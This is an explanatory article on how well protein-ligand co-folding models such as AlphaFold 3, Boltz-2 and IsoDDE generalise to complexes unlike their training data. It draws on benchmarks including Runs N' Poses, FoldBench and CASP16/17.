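Drug designers often work with a well-studied protein and a molecule that nobody has yet seen bound to it. These combinations can be hard to predict even though the protein is familiar, so designers need co-folding models, which predict a protein and its bound molecules together, to be accurate in such cases. AlphaFold 3 placed 76% of the ligands in the PoseBusters test within 2 Å of their true positions. How well that result applies to new drugs depends on how closely the test complexes resembled the model's training data.

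### Measuring the similarity of two complexes

Developers usually compare proteins and ligands with the training data separately. A protein commonly counts as new if its sequence is less than 40% identical to any in the training data. AlphaFold 3's developers also compared ligands by their chemical fingerprints, which record the small groups of atoms in a molecule, using a threshold of 85% similarity. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) shows that both thresholds miss close matches. Two proteins below 40% identity can have the same fold and binding pocket, and two ligands with different fingerprints can fill that pocket in the same way.

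Škrinjar and colleagues instead compare whole binding sites:

similarity = 100 × pocket coverage × SuCOS.

Pocket coverage is the share of residues within 6 Å of the test ligand that line up with residues around the training ligand. SuCOS runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the two ligands, in their bound shapes, overlap in volume and in the placement of chemical features. Suppose 16 of the 20 residues around a test ligand line up with a known pocket, and the ligands have a SuCOS of 0.5. The similarity is 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40. A well-known molecule in an unrelated pocket might have a SuCOS of 1 but a coverage of only 0.1, which gives a similarity of 10.

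A program calculates this score against the complexes in the training data and keeps the highest. The highest score is above 50 for 87% of the PoseBusters complexes, which explains much of why co-folding models do so well on them.

### Runs N' Poses

Škrinjar and colleagues built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses from 2,600 protein–ligand complexes. All are good-quality crystal structures that the PDB released between 30 September 2021, the training cut-off of the models they tested, and 9 January 2025. Even in this set, complexes similar to the training data far outnumber unfamiliar ones. The version on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, which leaves out the most common ligands, has 2,073 complexes, of which 477 have a similarity of 80 to 100 and only 76 have a similarity of 0 to 20.

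The team generated 25 candidate structures per complex with each of AlphaFold 3, Protenix, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 (another model of similar design). A prediction counted as successful if the ligand's RMSD was below 2 Å and its lDDT-PLI, an lDDT calculated on the distances between protein and ligand, was above 0.8. The second condition matters because 8.3% of all predictions had a low RMSD but the wrong contacts with the protein.

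The success rate of all four models rose with similarity to the training data. In the 0–20 similarity band, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 23.3% of complexes, according to Isomorphic Labs' figures in *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. On the benchmark's low-similarity complexes, Jang and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 26 of 90 ligands (28.9%), ESMFold2 on 25 (27.8%) and Protenix on 19 (21.1%), so AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2 were practically tied. AlphaFold 3 reached 61.2% by the same two criteria on the ligands in FoldBench, which are not limited to unfamiliar complexes.

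The models typically failed by placing the ligand in the right pocket but in the wrong pose (position, orientation or shape). Errors in the predicted protein structure were rarely the cause. In 92% of AlphaFold 3's predictions, the residues around the ligand were in roughly the right arrangement. At a similarity of 30 or higher, the closest training complex also had, on average, a protein over 60% identical in sequence and a pocket coverage above 80%.

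Škrinjar and colleagues checked whether unfamiliar complexes are harder for any method by using Glide, a program that fits ligands into pockets by estimating physical forces. They gave it the true shape of each protein with its ligand bound and the location of the pocket. Glide did about equally well in every similarity band, so the physics of the unfamiliar complexes is not unusual. The test is weak evidence on whether Glide is better than AlphaFold 3, because nobody has the bound shape of the protein before solving the complex.

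A cruder method came quite close to AlphaFold 3 on test complexes in the higher similarity bands, especially when only RMSD counted. For each test complex, a program took the closest training complex, modelled the new protein on the old one, and laid the new ligand over the old ligand. The researchers used the true structure to find the closest training complex and to pick the best of the program's 25 poses (they picked AlphaFold 3's best pose in the same way). Because of this help, the comparison can't prove that AlphaFold 3 copies, but it does show that copying would be enough to explain most of its success on familiar complexes.

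The models did better, however, on ligands with more than 100 close analogues in the training data, such as nucleotides, amino acids and the cofactors that many enzymes share. These molecules accounted for most of the successes in the lowest bands. Because they occur in many different proteins, the training data included them in many kinds of pocket, and the models had apparently learned something about them that carried over to new pockets. A typical drug molecule appears in only a few structures, often with the same protein each time.

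The benchmark also tests the effect of new data more directly than the comparisons between Boltz-2 and other models described earlier. Because its training cut-off was later, Boltz-2 had access to over 25,000 more PDB entries than Boltz-1. Škrinjar and colleagues compared the two models on complexes newer than both cut-offs, and measured similarity against each model's own training data. At a given similarity, Boltz-2 did no better than Boltz-1. But the additional entries moved some test complexes into higher similarity bands, where predictions succeed more often. For example, if a laboratory deposits a structure of an inhibitor bound to an enzyme in 2022, a related inhibitor from 2024 will resemble something in the training data. New structures of this kind help the model predict similar molecules, but seem to do little for others.

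Confidence scores were of limited help. The most confident of a model's 25 candidates was usually not much better than one picked at random. Using the true structure to choose the best candidate raised the success rate, but the rate still fell as similarity to the training data fell, so in many cases no candidate was right. The ipTM cut-off that best separated right predictions from wrong ones was 0.75 for Chai-1 and 0.99 for Protenix, so a chemist who used the same cut-off for both would misjudge many predictions. Boltz-steering's physical corrections removed most overlaps and handedness errors, but the success rate still fell with similarity.

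Reviewers of the 2025 preprint *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* pointed out that AlphaFold 3's developers had used structures from September 2021 to January 2023 to choose between versions of the model. Some of these structures may also be in the benchmark. If so, AlphaFold 3's scores are slightly too high. This may explain part of its small lead over the other three models, but not the trend that all four share. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* describes a separate benchmark, PoseBench, and also finds that co-folding models generally beat older docking programs but have trouble with new binding poses.

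### Binding sites that should reject the ligand

A model that has learned how atoms attract and repel one another should move a ligand whose binding site no longer suits it. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested this on CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The researchers replaced all eleven residues that touch the ATP with glycine, which has almost no side chain, then with bulky phenylalanine, and then with residues as different as possible from the originals in size and polarity.

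They also altered ligands. They added methyl groups to glucose, which blocks the hydrogen bonds that hold it in an enzyme called glucose dehydrogenase, and they replaced the negatively charged end of ATP with positively charged groups. To check what should happen, they ran physical simulations that estimate how much of the time each ligand stays bound. The four models were AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom:

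| Test | Share of time bound in simulation | Where the models put the ligand |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 with ATP, unchanged | 61% | In the site (all four) |
| Contact residues changed to glycine | 42% | In the site (all four) |
| Changed to phenylalanine | 0% | Wholly in the site (Chai-1, RoseTTAFold All-Atom), or shifted but still drawn to it |
| Changed to dissimilar residues | 0% | In the site, with little change of pose |
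| Glucose with six methyl groups | 0% | Out of the site (Chai-1), or near it (the others) |
| ATP with a charge of +3 | 0% | Partly displaced (AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1), or hardly moved (the others) |

The change to glycine gives the weakest evidence of the five alterations, because the simulation suggests that ATP would still bind fairly often. In the phenylalanine test, phenylalanine fills the binding site, and atoms overlapped in some of the predicted structures.

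CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the three changes on a complex that was not, the enzyme MEK1 bound to an inhibitor. Three of the four models kept the inhibitor in nearly the same pose each time. The researchers then altered the binding sites of 285 complexes from a standard collection and tested only AlphaFold 3 on them. Whichever change they made, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had placed correctly stayed where they were. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, the share within 2 Å of the original pose fell from 78% to between 42% and 52%. The models respond to such changes, but far less than the simulations indicate they should.

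These inputs may be too artificial to show much, since evolution doesn't replace eleven residues of a binding site at once and leave the rest of the protein alone. Masters and colleagues note that a database search with the altered sequence probably finds the same relatives and templates as before, so most of the model's input still describes a protein that binds ATP. The model also has to put the ligand somewhere, because it can't output that the ligand doesn't bind, and nearly everything it learned from was a complex that had formed. AlphaFold 3's training included DNA placed apart from randomly chosen proteins, but the sets listed earlier contain nothing similar for ligands. The old pocket may be a reasonable guess under these conditions.

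The objection is partly fair for the altered proteins but less so for the altered ligands, since chemists routinely add methyl groups and change charges when designing drugs. It also can't explain similar errors on natural complexes. In one Runs N' Poses example, all four tested models gave part of a ligand the wrong handedness, although the input specified the correct one. Škrinjar and colleagues suspect that the models followed the closest ligand in the training data. In another example, AlphaFold 3 predicted the active form of an enzyme whose crystal structure showed the inactive form.

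### Sampling the shapes that Boltz-2 considers likely

Tests like these examine one predicted structure at a time. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, November 2026) measured the probability a model assigns to each of a protein's possible shapes. Estimating these probabilities by generating structures and counting them would take many runs for rare shapes, since a shape with a probability of one in 10,000 would turn up only about once in 10,000 runs.

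A diffusion module starts from random noise and adds more along the way, so these random numbers fully determine the finished structure. Hasyim's method, transition path sampling, takes a completed run, keeps it up to some step, and changes the noise after that:

ξ′ = ρξ + √(1 − ρ²) × z.

Here ξ is the old noise, z is fresh noise, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.9, the new noise is 0.9 times the old noise plus 0.44 times the fresh noise. Changing the noise at an early step can produce a very different structure, while changing it at a late step alters only details.

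The program accepts the new structure with probability

min(1, exp(V_old − V_new)),

where V is a penalty that grows for shapes the program has already visited often. If V is 2 for the old shape and 3 for the new one, the program accepts the move 37% of the time, and it always accepts the reverse move. The penalty drives the search towards rare shapes. Because the program knows the penalty exactly, it can correct for it afterwards and recover the probabilities of the original model. In a simple artificial example with two stable states, the method raised the share of samples in the region between them from 0.1% to 8.1%.

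Hasyim applied the method to Boltz-2 with several targets, including the tiny, fast-folding protein chignolin, MEK1 with an inhibitor, and EF-Tu, which helps bacteria build proteins. For EF-Tu, the search found compact, half-open and open shapes. The movements of its domains followed the differences between crystal structures, and only the half-open shape was far from anything in the training data. Boltz-2's shapes were physically reasonable overall, but it gave too much probability to shapes resembling known crystal structures. Hasyim concludes that the model has learned some physics and has also memorised.

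That agrees with the results for the altered binding sites, where the models shifted some ligands a little but seldom far enough. But it may not apply equally to AlphaFold 3, because Boltz-2's training data included physical simulations of moving proteins, from which it could have learned shapes that the PDB lacks.

### IsoDDE and its undisclosed method

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a private drug-design system, and reported that it succeeded on 50% of the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses, compared with 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. In a set of 76 complexes, a gap of 27 points is unlikely to be luck, although a gap of seven or eight points easily could be. The company also showed successes on pockets that open only when a ligand binds. On FoldBench, IsoDDE reached 76.0% for ligands, compared with 64.9% for AlphaFold 3.

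These results are the main evidence that the weakness on unfamiliar ligands can be reduced. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who develops open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" and added that outsiders "know nothing of the details". The company's 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), gives results but very little about design or training.

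Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the gain came from a better method or from better data. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, credited a combination of computing power, data and algorithms. Its director of machine learning, Michael Schaarschmidt, said its data strategy covers public data, synthetic data and sources the company will try to license. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda noted that the report followed long efforts to obtain drug companies' private structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because Corso's team is still making gains with public data.

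The missing information also makes the 50% harder to interpret. The similarity bands of Runs N' Poses compare each test complex with the public PDB up to September 2021. If IsoDDE also trained on private structures of similar ligands in similar pockets, some complexes in the lowest band resembled its training data. Isomorphic describes the complexes in that band as highly dissimilar to IsoDDE's training set, and Jaderberg says the company has other versions, with different data sources, for work with its partners. But nobody outside the company can recalculate the similarities without a list of the training structures. If Isomorphic's description is right, the result shows that a model can learn to place unfamiliar ligands much better than AlphaFold 3 does; otherwise, part of the gain comes from training on similar structures.

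### Antibodies and the value of many candidates

An antibody and its target have no shared evolutionary record of which residues touch, because the immune system makes each new antibody within an animal's lifetime by recombining and mutating genes. The most variable part of an antibody, a loop called CDR-H3, is often in the middle of the contact and has few close relatives to learn from. On 334 new complexes, IsoDDE placed the backbone of this loop within 2 Å in 70% of cases, compared with 58% for AlphaFold 3, according to the same IsoDDE article.

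Without evolutionary evidence, a model may propose a different arrangement each time it runs, so generating many candidates can help. It also makes the choice between them more important. FoldBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 170 antibody interfaces and 526 protein–ligand interfaces. For each model, Jang and colleagues report the average success rate of 25 candidates and the success rate of the most confident one:

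| Model | Antibody, average candidate (%) | Antibody, most confident (%) | Ligand, average candidate (%) | Ligand, most confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 43.3 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 61.2 |
| Protenix | 42.7 | 47.6 | 61.5 | 62.7 |
| ESMFold2 | 46.7 | 52.4 | 62.9 | 64.3 |
| OpenDDE | 56.2 | 59.4 | 54.4 | 55.3 |

Choosing predictions by confidence added three to nine percentage points for antibodies. It added hardly anything for ligands, and with AlphaFold 3 it was slightly worse than picking at random, much as Škrinjar and colleagues had found on Runs N' Poses.

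OpenDDE, an open model from July 2026, is the strongest of the four on antibodies and the weakest on ligands. Its developers, the OpenDDE Project, built a new test from 164 recently released antibody complexes (*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, 2026). OpenDDE's most confident prediction was acceptable for 66.4% of the interfaces, compared with 51.0% for ESMFold2, 50.0% for Protenix, 25.0% for Boltz-1 and 21.9% for OpenFold3. Jang and colleagues report 47.7% for AlphaFold 3 on this test, so the best open models have at least caught up with it on antibodies.

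OpenDDE scores below IsoDDE on FoldBench, although its developers also describe it as reaching IsoDDE's level. IsoDDE's reported success rate on antibodies is 75.6%, while OpenDDE's is 70.0% by its developers' measurement and 59.4% by Jang and colleagues'. On ligands the gap is about 20 points. The two measurements of OpenDDE differ by over ten points on the same benchmark, which is a reason to treat any developer's reported lead of a few points with caution.

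The OpenDDE Project also found that always picking the best candidate would raise the share of acceptable predictions on its new test from 66.4% to 80.1%. With hundreds of random seeds, the model produced an acceptable candidate for over 90% of FoldBench's antibody complexes. The candidates it ranked first improved much less. The share of these that were high quality, with a DockQ above 0.8, rose from about 28% with one seed to about 34% with the largest number of seeds.

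Part of the large gain with perfect selection comes simply from generating many candidates. If each candidate had an independent 5% chance of being right, 72% of complexes would have at least one right answer among 25 candidates, since 1 − 0.95²⁵ = 0.72. A random pick would still be right only 5% of the time. A rising best-of-many score therefore shows that the model can generate the right answer, but not that it can reliably predict it.

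IsoDDE appears to choose better among its candidate predictions than OpenDDE. Its share of high-quality predictions on the 334 new complexes was 39%, compared with 17% for AlphaFold 3 and 2% for Boltz-2, and rose to 59% when it used 1,000 seeds. But IsoDDE and OpenDDE were evaluated on different test sets, so the results don't show directly which system ranks its candidates better.

Combining models also helps with antibodies, but much less with unfamiliar ligands. When Jang and colleagues added the other models' pair representations to ESMFold2's, its success rate on the new antibody test rose from 48.7% to 60.5%. On the low-similarity ligands from Runs N' Poses, it rose only from 27.8% to 28.9%, which is one more ligand out of 90. Protenix gained about ten percentage points on the antibodies and about four on the ligands. The most likely reason is that the four models learned from largely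 the same public complexes, so they have similar gaps in what they learned about ligands.

### CASP16 and the plateau

By CASP16, the 2024 CASP round, predictions of single-protein backbones had little room left to improve. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, call the prediction of single chains and domains "largely solved". The organisers spoke of a performance plateau after the large jumps in 2020 for single proteins and in 2022 for complexes.

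The plateau was well below experimental accuracy for several kinds of target. CASP reports that deep learning often fell short of that accuracy on ligands, especially when there were few related structures. For RNA and DNA, deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and both kinds of method failed badly without related structures. Škrinjar and colleagues report that methods that combined poses from known complexes often matched AlphaFold 3 on the ligand targets they were used on, which is consistent with the copying test on Runs N' Poses.

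CASP16 also asked groups to model proteins and complexes in more than one shape. *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16* reports that for five targets some groups modelled both shapes with a TM-score above 0.75. The predictors generally missed the details that distinguish the two shapes, except for one complex that had an available template of the unbound protein. For three RNA targets and a protein–DNA complex, no model reached 0.75.

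### CASP17

The organisers built the 2026 round, CASP17, around these weaknesses. Predictors worked from spring to late summer, and CASP scheduled the results for 29 November, the day before its conference opened in Rome. Predictors modelled complexes of several chains in two stages, first without being told the stoichiometry (how many copies of each chain the complex contains) and then with that information.

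A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places with a system called EnsembleFold, according to Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The table sets these places beside the categories that CASP had announced:

| Category | Difficulty that CASP wanted to test | First places reported for the team |
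|---|---|---|
| Immune complexes | Antibodies, nanobodies and T-cell receptors with their targets | First stage, and both stages combined |
| Difficult proteins and complexes | Membrane proteins, few relatives, very large assemblies | Single proteins, complexes overall, stoichiometry |
| Ligands | Realistic drug-design complexes | None |
| RNA and DNA | Targets without related structures | Protein–nucleic acid complexes, among automatic servers only |
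| Several shapes | Two or more known shapes, or indirect measurements | None |
| Accuracy estimates | Judging models of complexes and nucleic acids | All three sets of models |

These ranks show only that other groups did worse. In 2018 the first AlphaFold won the hardest category with an average GDT of 61, too low for most laboratory uses. In 2024 the most successful group on antibodies still did poorly on three of eight targets. The team that placed first for immune complexes in 2026 may have predicted most of them well, or it may have got two in five right while every other group got fewer. Mao and Yang give no accuracy scores that would show which. Even with scores, comparing 2026 with 2024 would need care, because CASP had deliberately asked for harder targets.

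EnsembleFold gathers additional evolutionary data, runs several prediction programs in parallel, and chooses among their structures by estimating the quality of each. The team's server page, Nankai University's *MIEnsembles-Server*, also mentions clustering structures and sampling alignments. This approach suits antibodies, because single models often produce a good candidate for them but don't rank it first. The team's first places for estimating accuracy are consistent with this approach. But selection can't supply a structure that none of the programs produced. On Runs N' Poses, having no correct pose among the candidates was a bigger obstacle than choosing the wrong one.
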